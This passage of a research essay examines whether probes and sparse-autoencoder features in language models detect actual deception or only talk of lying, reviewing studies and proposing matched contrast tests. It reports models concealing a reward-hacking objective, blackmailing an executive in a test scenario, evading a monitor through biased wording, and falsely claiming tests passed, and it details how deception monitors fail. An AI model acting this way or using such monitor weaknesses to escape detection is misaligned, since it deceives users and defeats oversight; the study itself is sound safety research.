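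*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, also points out that most of the evaluators come from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the screening of Mythos Preview's transcripts, where a Claude-based pipeline decided which clusters were only about reading or fiction. If Claude models tend to accept innocent explanations, such as keeping file comparisons clean, the pipeline could discard real concealment as a false alarm before any person saw it. Having people read a random sample of the discarded clusters would reveal such mistakes and provide the missing figure for benign flags.

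## Detectors built to separate lying from talk of lying

Anthropic's researchers saw concealment features activate in Claude Mythos Preview and then looked for innocent explanations. Other researchers first collect lies and honest replies, then search the model's activity for whatever distinguishes them. They have to control for other differences between the two groups, or they may detect only the topic of lying.

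### An order to answer falsely

The simplest way to make a model lie is to instruct it to. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B factual statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and had them answer "True" or "False". In one prompt, they told the model that it was an honest assistant and should assess the statement correctly. In another, they called it "a dishonest AI assistant" that "must always be deceptive" and told it to assess the statement incorrectly. A neutral prompt mentioned neither honesty nor deception. They recorded the model's activity just before the answer, ran it through public SAEs and compared the average strength of each feature across prompts.

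The truthful and neutral prompts produced nearly the same pattern of features, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive prompt changed the pattern much more, especially around layers 10 to 16 in Llama. A few features were active mostly under one type of prompt. One in layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful prompt, and one in layer 32 mainly under the deceptive prompt. Long and colleagues call these "deception-associated features".

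The statements were the same in both groups, but all the positive examples contained the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and none of the negative ones did. A feature that fires after an instruction to lie (6) would produce this result whether or not the model then lied. A feature for reversing an answer, which a model would also need for a harmless game of opposites, would produce it too. Presumably nobody was deceived, because the person reading the answer had asked for a wrong one.

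The models also did not always follow the deceptive prompt. On CommonClaim, a set of varied statements, Gemma was right 78% of the time with the neutral prompt and 43% with the deceptive one. Reversing every answer would have left it right only 22% of the time, so it must have kept at least a fifth of its answers unchanged. A feature for lying should distinguish those answers from the reversed ones, but the feature averages combine them.

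*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses a control experiment to separate the instruction to deceive from the lie itself. It takes probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions and tests them on inserted replies that make no claim about the fact in question. These replies cannot be lies, but the probes still distinguish the two instructions. When the model wrote its own replies in a game, such probes did not rank the actual lies consistently. Another control could keep the words about deception but apply them to someone else, for example by telling the model that another assistant was dishonest and asking the model to assess the statement correctly.

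### A deception probe trained on true sentences

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research used a similar contrast to train a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, then inserted the same true sentence as its reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest animal on earth". They ignored the last five tokens so that the probe was trained only on the part of the sentence that could still have ended in a falsehood.

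The measured words are therefore identical, and ideally the remaining difference would be the model's intention to finish the sentence deceptively. But the instructions still differ, and the researchers point out that the training examples contain no actual deception. The probe gives a score to every token, and the score of a reply is the average over its $T$ tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t + b\right)$$

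The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of Llama's replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, would exceed it. They tested the probe on replies that Llama wrote in four situations. In the first, it played a character with a reason to lie. In the second, it had traded on inside information and had to report to its manager. In the third, it had made the same kind of trade and had to answer the manager's follow-up question. In the fourth, it was instructed to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science. The probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. Its AUROC for separating deceptive from honest replies within the same situation ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

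But honest replies in these situations also scored much higher than ordinary chat, often high enough for the detector to flag them. In one role-play, an employee admitted to his manager that he had exaggerated his part in a project, and this confession scored in the 100th percentile of the chat replies. Among the 9,994 chat replies, the two that scored highest were answers to harmless requests, one to edit a word incorrectly and the other to add a contradiction to a sentence. Sarcastic and satirical replies also scored high.

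Another test used pairs of similar role-play scenarios, only one of which gave the character a reason to lie. Llama sometimes told the truth despite having a reason to lie, and those honest answers scored significantly higher on the probe than honest answers in the other scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that the probe responds partly to whether a scenario involves or rewards deception. They also think it tracks "something close to morality", which could explain why it flags confessions of past misdeeds.

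Ordinary chat is an easy negative. A detector that recognises conversations about deception but cannot tell a lie from a confession would flag every lie, because all four test situations involve deception. It would also raise few false alarms on the Alpaca requests, which the researchers chose because they rarely involve deception. It could therefore match the 95% to 99% result without distinguishing lying from talk of lying.

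Comparing honest and deceptive replies within each situation is a harder test, and it shows that the probe detects more than the topic, because a pure topic detector would have an AUROC of about 0.5. But this comparison excludes replies that the grader found ambiguous. When the researchers also sorted these into honest and deceptive, the AUROC for role-play fell from 0.964 to 0.913.

The researchers also trained a second probe on role-play scenarios in which the character always had a reason to lie, so the scenario could not reveal which replies were deceptive. This probe was less sensitive to whether a scenario concerned deception, but was much worse at separating lies from ordinary chat. The first probe therefore probably separated lies from chat partly by detecting the kind of scenario. Its success also depended on the layer. Two layers later, a probe of the same kind caught almost none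 of the insider-trading lies at the 1% threshold, although it still separated honest from deceptive replies fairly well.

Examples labelled as deceptive also need checking. In another scenario, an auditor asked Llama whether it had ever done anything questionable, and in about half its answers it didn't acknowledge a dubious task. The probe distinguished these answers with an AUROC of 0.872. But Llama's written reasoning suggested that it had not recognised the task as dubious, so the researchers could not establish that it was being deceptive and left the scenario out of their main results.

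### Falsehoods that deceive nobody

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested Apollo's two probes on replies that contain falsehoods or deceitful lines but are not meant to mislead. In some, the model answers sarcastically, plays a game that allows only wrong answers, or speaks as a medieval peasant. In others, it translates a deceptive line or recites one like an actor rehearsing a scene. The probes often flagged these examples of quotation (3) and fiction (4) as deception. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing any probe for deceptive intent on hallucinations and sarcasm, which can be false without being deceptive.

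von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reasons behind such failures. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The resulting dataset contains 8,916 answers.

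At first, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's prompt. A reconstruction of Apollo's instruction-trained probe scored 0.862 on Llama in this setup. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt, and the score fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. The score of another probe, which reads the model's activity at its answer to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

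Three further tests each reversed something that usually goes together with truth. In the first, false answers were more likely than true ones. In the second, the character privately held a false belief. In the third, the false answer followed the instruction and the true one broke it. For example, when the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the two answers compared were "(13)" and "[11]". Apollo's probe scored 0.170 on this third test, so it usually ranked the false answer as more truthful. All but one of the other earlier probes scored below 0.4. Models usually follow instructions and answer truthfully at the same time, so a probe can learn to detect obedience and still appear to detect lies.

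von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts and added questions on which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. Here the true answer was the disobedient one. This probe scored 0.976 when the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. But the researchers count any answer that contradicts the assistant's usual view as a lie, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition because false content can harm users whatever the reason for it. Their probe is therefore a good detector of statements that conflict with the model's usual answers, but it would presumably also flag a novelist's dishonest character.

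There are probably other confounds. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three further tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Lies that nobody requested

A detector trained and tested on instructed lies may not recognise spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that distinguished truthful responses almost perfectly from instructed lies but barely from spontaneous ones. The overall score could hide this weakness because spontaneous lies were rare, making up 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses from a model with 8 billion parameters and 122 of 2,928 from one with 70 billion.

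The comparison used a deceptive and a truthful response to the same scenario, so the gap isn't just due to spontaneous lies occurring in harder scenarios. But some of the labels may be wrong. In one scenario about the safety of a donated shipment, the "deceptive" response disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one, so the detector may have been right to give the two responses scores within 0.01 of each other.

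Labels can also mean different things for instructed and spontaneous lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses a language model to judge spontaneous responses by their content, but labels instructed responses by their system prompt. If a model disobeys an order to deceive, its honest response is still labelled deceptive. If the model's activity differs between the two kinds of lies, the labelling could be part of the reason.

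Detectors may also use style as a shortcut. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on narrow sets of contrasting examples seem to rely on traits such as hedging, shorter responses and changes in register. Probes trained on more varied data generalised beyond these traits. A detector could therefore fail even on a contrast set that never mentions deception, because the model writes more briefly when it lies.

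### Concealing or confessing an objective

Another design compares a model hiding something with the same model admitting it. Researchers trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to exploit flaws in an automated scoring system and to conceal this objective. They published the model with a dataset of 3,573 prompts, each with one response that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. An independent researcher fed the responses to the model, averaged the activity at layer 50 over each response, and passed the averages through an SAE with 65,536 features.

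With so many features, some will differ by chance. The researcher therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

Forty-three features passed this threshold and were more active on the concealing responses. One of the five listed examples has a reported p-value of $4.47 \times 10^{-6}$, which is above the threshold, so the exact count needs checking.

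The signal vanished when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation. Most of that average came from the system prompt and the user's messages, which are the same for both responses in a pair. Suppose the response has $n$ tokens, the whole conversation has $N$, and a direction in the activity differs by $\delta$ on average between the two responses. If the responses are equally long, the difference in the whole-conversation average is only

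$$\frac{n}{N}\,\delta$$

If the response takes up 100 tokens of a 1,000-token conversation, nine tenths of the difference disappears. Variation between prompts can hide what remains, especially since the published code treats the two groups as independent samples instead of comparing each response with its partner. The diluted activity may also fall below a feature's firing threshold. Losing the signal doesn't show that the context was irrelevant to the concealment.

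It does show why the choice of tokens matters. If a user asks about hidden goals, a feature that fires on the question has detected the user's words. Measuring only the response avoids this, but here the researcher also removed the question before feeding the response to the model. The model therefore processed the response without its context, as it might process a quoted lie (3), and the features could respond only to the wording.

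The researcher's descriptions of two of the features support this interpretation. One often fires on phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and the other on openings such as "That's an excellent question". Honest assistants use both. In the original Llama, which has no hidden objective, the second feature still showed half as large a difference between the two kinds of response as it did in the trained model. Another feature, which missed the strict threshold, showed a larger difference in the original model than in the trained one.

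Feature 33404 is a better candidate for something connected with the concealment training, because its difference was 0.0168 in the trained model and close to zero in the original. But the dataset marks the concealing response as preferred, so if the model trained on these pairs, the feature might just respond to familiar or rewarded text. A general reward signal is less likely, because the concealment features did not distinguish the responses in another dataset, which concerned exploiting the scoring system rather than hiding the exploitation. A better test would use confessions that open with "That's an excellent question" and evasions that don't.

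### Honest and deceptive replies to one prompt

Sampling several replies to one prompt removes any difference in instructions between the honest and deceptive ones. Solshine's *nanochat-d32 Deception Behavioral SAEs*, a small follow-up to *The Secret Agenda*, uses this method. The 1.9-billion-parameter model nanochat-d32 produced 1,327 completions for nine prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 650 of them as deceptive and 677 as honest. A linear probe on the raw activity at layer 12 distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 84.5% for the best SAE. Steering with the most informative features had no detectable effect.

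Solshine warns that these figures mix two kinds of behaviour. Six prompts give the model a reason to disclose or conceal something, such as an accounting error. The other three assign it a secret identity, such as a werewolf. Completions for those three count as honest if they repeat the role and as deceptive if they drift from it, so the label measures whether the model stays in its role. A separate analysis of the first six is still planned. The model was also not trained as an assistant, so its deceptive completions are continuations of a text rather than attempts to pursue a goal.

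Combining prompts can also bring back the problem the design was meant to solve. If one prompt led to deception 80% of the time and another 20%, a probe could be right in 80% of cases just by recognising the prompt. The comparison therefore has to be between deceptive and honest responses to the same prompt.

Even then, the model's activity just before the reply is the same for every sample because the input is identical, so a probe could not detect an intention there that preceded only the deceptive replies. Differences appear only after random sampling selects different words. If deceptive replies tend to begin with "No" and honest ones with "Yes", a probe could succeed by detecting the first word.

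The comparison with SAEs is also weak. A bug made about half of the 8,192 features active at once in the type of SAE that did best, so that SAE's score is little evidence of how well a few active features can detect deception.

*Telling FIBS* uses repeated sampling on a larger scale and first checks what the model normally answers, keeping a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten. This check is an improvement because it provides evidence that the model could have answered otherwise. The method then adds a hint that favours a different answer and samples the model up to 16 times, looking for both the original answer and the one suggested by the hint. This yields between 197 and 601 usable questions per model. But a misleading hint can also persuade the model, in which case its new answer is a mistake. The model has lied only if it still represents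 its original answer as true.

### Different kinds of lies

Most of these designs use one kind of lie, while *Beyond Liars' Bench* tests whether probes work on several. In its four test sets, a model pretends to have a property it lacks, such as being human; denies knowing a user's gender, which it was told to keep secret; gives wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects when the context is harmful; or denies dangerous knowledge that it has. The training examples include fabrications, omissions and exaggerations.

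No one kind of lie worked best as training data for every test set. At the deeper of two layers in Mistral Small 3.1, fabrications worked best for detecting false claims about the model itself, while omissions worked best for both test sets involving harm. A mixture of all three kinds was never best. The study used 1,000 training examples and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

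At the deeper layer, a standard linear probe scored 0.84 on false claims about the model itself but only 0.13 on denials of dangerous knowledge, so it usually rated the denials as more honest than the truthful answers. The paper interprets this as an inverted internal representation of deception. A simpler explanation is that the denials sound like cautious refusals, while in the truthful answers the model admits to knowing something dangerous. A probe that tracks morality or caution would therefore rate the denials as more honest.

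The next table compares raw activity with SAE features on each test set in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, using AUROC averaged over seven kinds of probe.

| Test set | Raw activity | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about the model itself | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.46 | 0.42 |

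SAE features barely improved AUROC scores on the two sets involving harm, though the paper describes some gains there. No probe's score rose by more than 0.01, and every probe scored worse on denials of dangerous knowledge. Some probes did catch a larger share of lies, in one case 0.36 instead of 0.20, but a probe can do this simply by flagging more responses.

Most of the averages are close to chance, so the two methods look similar partly because they fail in the same way. Both methods did much better when probes were trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, scoring, for example, 0.92 on false claims about the model itself. This means there is some distinguishing information, though it might concern incidental differences within each set.

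*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that SAE features worked better than raw activations when the monitor could not spend extra computation on each text. The study tested a version of GPT-4o on tasks such as content moderation, where the monitor might have to decide whether a passage contains violence. On such a task, the monitor can be correct to flag a violent story as well as a threat, so it may not need to distinguish mentioning an act from performing it. Success is therefore weak evidence that SAE features would help separate lying from talk of lying.

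### A contrast set of four matched items

The coding assistant from the first section can illustrate a stricter test. In each of four transcripts, the assistant writes "I ran the tests and they all passed", and the detector measures activity only on that sentence.

1. **Lie:** The user asks for the test results. The log shows that the assistant never ran the tests.
2. **True report:** The user makes the same request, but the log shows that the tests ran and passed.
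3. **True report after an accusation:** The tests ran and passed, but the user has complained that earlier assistants lied about them, and the instructions reward a quick all-clear.
4. **Quoted lie:** The assistant never ran the tests. The user asks for an example of a false report for a training leaflet, and the assistant supplies the sentence.

The next table shows what a feature would do under four interpretations of its activity.

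| What the feature detects | Lie | True report | True report after an accusation | Quoted lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of the sentence | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Talk of lying or a reason to lie | Silent | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| A claim that conflicts with the log | Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| The assistant's own lie | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The plain true report rules out a feature that responds to the wording. The accusation rules out a feature that responds to talk of lying, and Apollo's probe might well fail on this item. The quotation rules out a feature that detects false statements or missing test runs, and it would be a hard test for von Klinski and colleagues' probe.

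A set counts as a success only if the lie scores higher than all three controls:

$$s_{\text{lie}} > \max\left(s_{\text{true}},\, s_{\text{accused}},\, s_{\text{quoted}}\right)$$

A detector that assigns scores at random will pass a quarter of the sets, so researchers would need many sets, with different tasks and sentences. They should keep some of the tasks out of the detector's training and let the model write the lies itself instead of inserting them into a transcript.

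Even a detector that passed might be tracking disobedience rather than lying, since the lie is the only reply that breaks the expectation that the assistant will report honestly. To check, the researchers could add an instruction to put every report in square brackets, then test the detector on a true report without them. If the detector fired on that report, it would be responding to the broken instruction.

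## What would show that a model represents its own intention to deceive

A feature that passes the test with four matched transcripts, firing only on the coding assistant's own lie, would be good for detecting such lies. But it might only register the lie as the assistant writes it, as an observer could. An intention to deceive would have to exist before the sentence and help produce it.

The statement that a model "represents deception" can therefore mean at least three things:

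1. The model has the concept of deception, which it needs in order to follow a crime story.
2. The model registers that a present act is deceptive, or looks deceptive.
3. The model has a plan to give somebody a false belief, and the plan guides what it does.

Safety researchers worry most about a model's plan to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish some outcome.

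A model could have such a plan without using the concept of deception. To plan its lie, the coding assistant has to represent that the tests never ran and that the user should come to believe they passed, but neither representation includes the idea of deceiving anyone. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) similarly points out, about Claude's sycophancy feature, that a system can be sycophantic without using the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. This may be another reason why features labelled "deception" did not activate in the Secret Agenda game.

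A plan to deceive doesn't require a false statement. "No test has failed" is true if no test has run, but it would mislead a user into thinking that the tests had passed. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

Each of the three claims needs different evidence:

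| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model has the concept | The feature fires on deceit in many settings, and not on similar text without deceit |
| The model registers its own deceptive act | With the topic held fixed, the feature fires on the act, and it responds to the assistant's deceit rather than a user's or a character's |
| A plan guides the act | The feature is active before the act, removing it prevents the act, and both results hold for new kinds of lie |

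The evidence for a plan also has to show that the plan is the assistant's own. A novelist, for example, plans a character's lies without deceiving the reader.

### One content, several attitudes

Philosophers distinguish the content of a mental state from the attitude a person takes toward it. You can believe that it will rain, hope that it will, or suppose that it will to work out what would follow. The content is the same each time, but your behaviour will differ. The next table shows four attitudes toward the content "the user thinks the tests passed".

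| Attitude | What the coding assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Belief | "You seem to have read the log as a pass, but it shows no run." |
| Supposition | "If you thought that the tests had passed, you might release the program today." |
| Wish to prevent it | "Please don't take my silence as a pass, because I haven't run the tests." |
| Intention | "I ran the tests and they all passed." |

A feature that represented this content could fire in all four cases, but only the last is deceptive, so the feature's activity alone can't establish that the model intends anything.

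An SAE usually shows which concepts are active but not how they combine. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Similarly, the concepts of deceiving, the user and the assistant could all be active in a system that represents a plan to deceive the user, a suspicion that the user is lying, or a resolution to be honest.

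Researchers have made some progress on detecting how models combine concepts. Chalmers describes a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues that first detects names and countries in a model's activity, then uses another probe to find which name goes with which country. It can recover that Greg lives in Italy even if the text also mentions other people and places. A similar method might recover who is deceiving whom, but it would not show whether the model intends the deception or only represents it as happening. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals, because training a probe for goals would require knowing independently what the model's goals are.

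He doesn't rule out that some features encode attitudes, such as uncertainty. If there were a feature for "this is what I am about to do", it would also fire on honest plans, such as the assistant's plan to rename a file. An intention to deceive would then consist of two parts that each look harmless alone, so monitoring only one of them would be a poor way to detect it.

### What a single flag is worth

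An example with invented numbers shows why the topic needs to be held fixed. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000,000 turns. It deceives the user in 10 of them, and 20,000 others mention deception. A deception feature fires on 80% of the deceptive turns, 60% of the 20,000 that mention deception, and 0.1% of the rest.

| Kind of turn | Number | Share on which the feature fires | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
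| Deceptive | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Mentions deception | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |
| Other | 979,990 | 0.1% | about 980 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | about 12,988 |

Only 8 of the 12,988 flags are real, or about one in 1,600. The likelihood ratio helps to explain why. It compares how often the feature fires on deceptive turns with how often it fires on some other kind of turn:

$$\text{against mentions: } \frac{0.80}{0.60} \approx 1.3 \qquad\qquad \text{against unrelated turns: } \frac{0.80}{0.001} = 800$$

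A flag is thus strong evidence that a turn relates to deception, but almost no evidence that the assistant is deceiving anyone. A turn is 2,000 times as likely to mention deception as to be deceptive before it is flagged, and still 1,500 times as likely afterwards.

An evaluation that used only ordinary chat as its honest examples would measure the ratio of 800 but not the ratio of 1.3 against mentions, which a contrast set measures. If developers used a contrast set to improve the feature until it fired on only 0.6% of mentions, the ratio against mentions would rise to about 133, and false alarms from mentions would fall from 12,000 to 120. But the 980 flags from unrelated turns would remain, so fewer than 1% of all flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the feature could fire on only about 8 of the 999,990 honest turns.

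Despite these numbers, the original feature would be a reasonable way to choose which turns to read, though a very bad reason to accuse a model of lying. Somebody who read only the flagged turns would find eight of the ten deceptions while reading roughly one turn in 77.

### Whose deception a feature represents

Anthropic has tested how a model represents which speaker is in a given state, though for emotions rather than deception. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion. They then ran the dialogues through Claude Sonnet 4.5 and calculated directions for 171 emotions in four situations: the assistant's emotion during its own turns, the human's emotion during the human's turns, and each speaker's emotion during the other's turns.

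The direction for a speaker's emotion was very similar whether the speaker was the assistant or the human. The directions for the other party's emotion also resembled each other, but they were nearly at right angles to those for the speaker's. Claude therefore represents "the one speaking is afraid" separately from "the other one is afraid", but the researchers found no direction specific to the Assistant. The pattern held when they replaced the two roles with generic names.

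No one has shown that deception works this way. If it does, the model's activity should differ between a lie the assistant tells (8) and a user's lie that the assistant notices (5). The assistant's lie would be harder to distinguish from a lie in fiction (4), since Mara is the speaker of her own line. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions calculated from third-person stories were closer to those for the present speaker than to those for the other party. Presenting the stories as something the Assistant was telling a user hardly changed the directions.

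The same design would suit deception. Researchers could write dialogues in which only the human deceives, only the assistant does, both do or neither does, then measure a feature on each speaker's turns. They would also need replies in which an honest assistant tells a story about a liar. If a feature fired on the assistant's lies but not on the story, that would be better evidence that it is tied to the Assistant than anything in the emotion study.

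An inactive feature is also hard to interpret. The emotion directions mostly tracked whichever emotion mattered for the next few words rather than a character's lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting representation by training a classifier on dialogues that included characters who hid their feelings. When the emotion was hidden, the classifier chose correctly among 15 emotions 76% of the time. But on ordinary documents, its highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

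A model may store a lasting state at earlier tokens and look it up when needed. A plan to deceive might work this way. A coding assistant could decide early in a session to hide that it hadn't run the tests, show no sign of the plan during 50 ordinary edits, and retrieve it for the final report. Measuring a deception feature during those edits would then miss the plan.

### Before the act

An intention to deceive should exist before the deception, and the emotion study shows that some information about a reply can exist before its first word. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from the expected tone of the reply, such as one from a user cheerfully ignoring chest pains. Activation along the emotion directions during the reply correlated at 0.87 with activation at the last token before it, and at 0.59 with activation at the end of the user's message.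 The activation just before the reply apparently reflected the tone of Claude's coming answer and not just the user's mood.

They also studied a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that the executive who is about to restrict it is having an affair, and can blackmail him. They sampled 50 responses to each of six versions of the prompt. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final one suspected a test too often to blackmail anyone. Just before the response, the "desperate" direction was more active on the prompts that led to blackmail more often, and the "calm" direction was less active.

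Activity that is identical for all 50 responses to a prompt can't predict which of them will contain blackmail, but across several prompts it can still predict how often blackmail occurs. However, six prompts are few, and the ones that produced more blackmail may also have contained more desperate language.

For the coding assistant, one could vary how bad the consequences of an honest report would be and measure the feature just before the report begins. If the model writes out its reasoning first, one has to measure the feature before any mention of the lie in that reasoning.

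### Removing the feature

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model. Adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail substantially more common, and subtracting it made blackmail less common. So the direction was active before the act and affected it. But desperation can make blackmail more likely without being a plan to blackmail anyone.

A feature can therefore meet the requirements of timing and effect without being an intention. Removing the feature and testing what else the model can still do should show whether it is one. The next table gives the expected results for the coding assistant.

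| Ability after removal | Concept removed | Recognition removed | Plan removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story about a liar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Say, when asked, that its report would be misleading | No | No | Yes |
| Lie about the tests | Possibly | Yes | No |

The assistant might still lie after losing the concept of deception, because planning to deceive does not require that concept. It could even lie more often if recognizing deception normally leads it to stop. Recognition may have led Claude Mythos Preview to stop when Anthropic amplified a feature for unsafe code in that model.

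The last column doesn't fully distinguish a plan from a state like desperation, since a calmer assistant might also stop lying while keeping its other abilities. But a plan has a specific aim, so changing the aim should change the lie. If researchers could replace "the user believes that the tests passed" with "the user believes that the tests failed", the assistant should invent a failure, which reducing its desperation would not make it do.

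Real results will be less clear than those in the table, because other features may carry the same information and removing the feature may damage the model's general ability.

### New kinds of lie

A detector that only works on the lies used to build it may have found something that merely accompanies those lies. *Did you lie*, a LessWrong post, tested detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to lie, using the models' written reasoning to check that they held the belief their answers contradicted. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector based on the model's activity or its token probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training.

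These detectors evidently don't track something that all lies share. Smith and colleagues doubt that all kinds of deception have a common mechanism, and by default they expect each of the simpler kinds to have its own. A model trained to lie in a particular setting might just give the wrong answer there out of habit, without needing a plan.

Lie detection also depends on finding out what a model represents as true, which has proved difficult even in very basic cases. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They trained it on statements about animals, cities and other subjects, and it classified new scientific statements correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37% and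 41%, which is worse than guessing.

Levinstein and Herrmann next added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the probes' training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences. A lie detector built on such a probe would often confuse lies with honest denials.

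A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate, coherent (for instance, it should not mark both a statement and its negation as true) and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it when generating text. Each requirement is a matter of degree. The truth probe failed the negation test, which is a test of coherence.

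A representation of the model's own intention to deceive should behave consistently across subjects and influence the output, and that output should conflict with what the model represents as true. A feature that increased false statements by making the model repeat misconceptions would not meet the last condition.

### The case for calling these features an intention

People who think that features can amount to an intention may start from what an intention does in a person, which is to combine with beliefs to produce acts that bring about its aim. Suppose that a pattern in the coding assistant's activity represents the user's future belief that the tests passed, and combines with the record that the tests were not run to produce a false report. Suppose also that the assistant stops making the false report when researchers remove the pattern. On this view, the pattern is an intention because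 it does everything an intention does, and it makes no sense to ask whether a real intention lies behind it.

A feature that fires on fiction could still be part of how a model represents its own intention to deceive. A person presumably uses the same concept of lying to follow a novel and to plan a lie. The toxic persona feature fires on fictional villains, but it also influenced GPT-4o's conduct.

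This view doesn't require the model to be conscious. Chalmers suggests talking about "generalized propositional attitudes", which include simple goals and representations in systems without minds. In this sense, a thermostat has the goal of bringing the room to a certain temperature. He also describes theories on which a state's content depends partly on its use, meaning the processing and behaviour it produces. Steering experiments provide evidence of use, but a list of top-activating examples cannot.

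Language models could have beliefs and intentions even though they are trained to predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the common objection that a next-word predictor can't believe or intend anything confuses the goal of a system's training with the means the system uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the related argument that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything that models do. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a given model has a given intention.

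### The case for recognition or role-play

Sceptics can accept this account of intention and still deny that the evidence meets its conditions. They can explain most of the known cases as recognition, role-play, a trained reflex or a sincere error.

Role-play is the hardest of these to exclude. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a public honesty benchmark, in which it guards secret documents under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach. When the President asked about a breach, Gemini assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, Gemini often guessed AI researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. A feature for deception might fire strongly during this scene even though Gemini probably represented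 the President as a character in a story.

A reflex can look as deceptive as a deliberate act. An opossum that plays dead misleads its predator without needing any idea of what the predator believes. Smith and colleagues contrast this with a poker player, who bluffs in order to change what an opponent believes. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second model to judge. Training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task.

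A prompt may sometimes change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was hard to talk out of this identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

All these cases are hard to interpret because we are unsure about both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so several combinations of the two can explain the same reply. With an animal, we can often work out what it believes from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. A conversation with a model offers few further clues, since the model does little in it except produce text.

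Defenders of the first view can reasonably reply that the coding assistant acts as well as talks, and that its actions are logged. If it falsely tells a real user that the tests passed, the user is misled even if the model is in some sense playing a dishonest programmer. Smith and colleagues agree that agents are a promising place to look for clearer cases. The Mythos Preview sessions involve agents of this kind.

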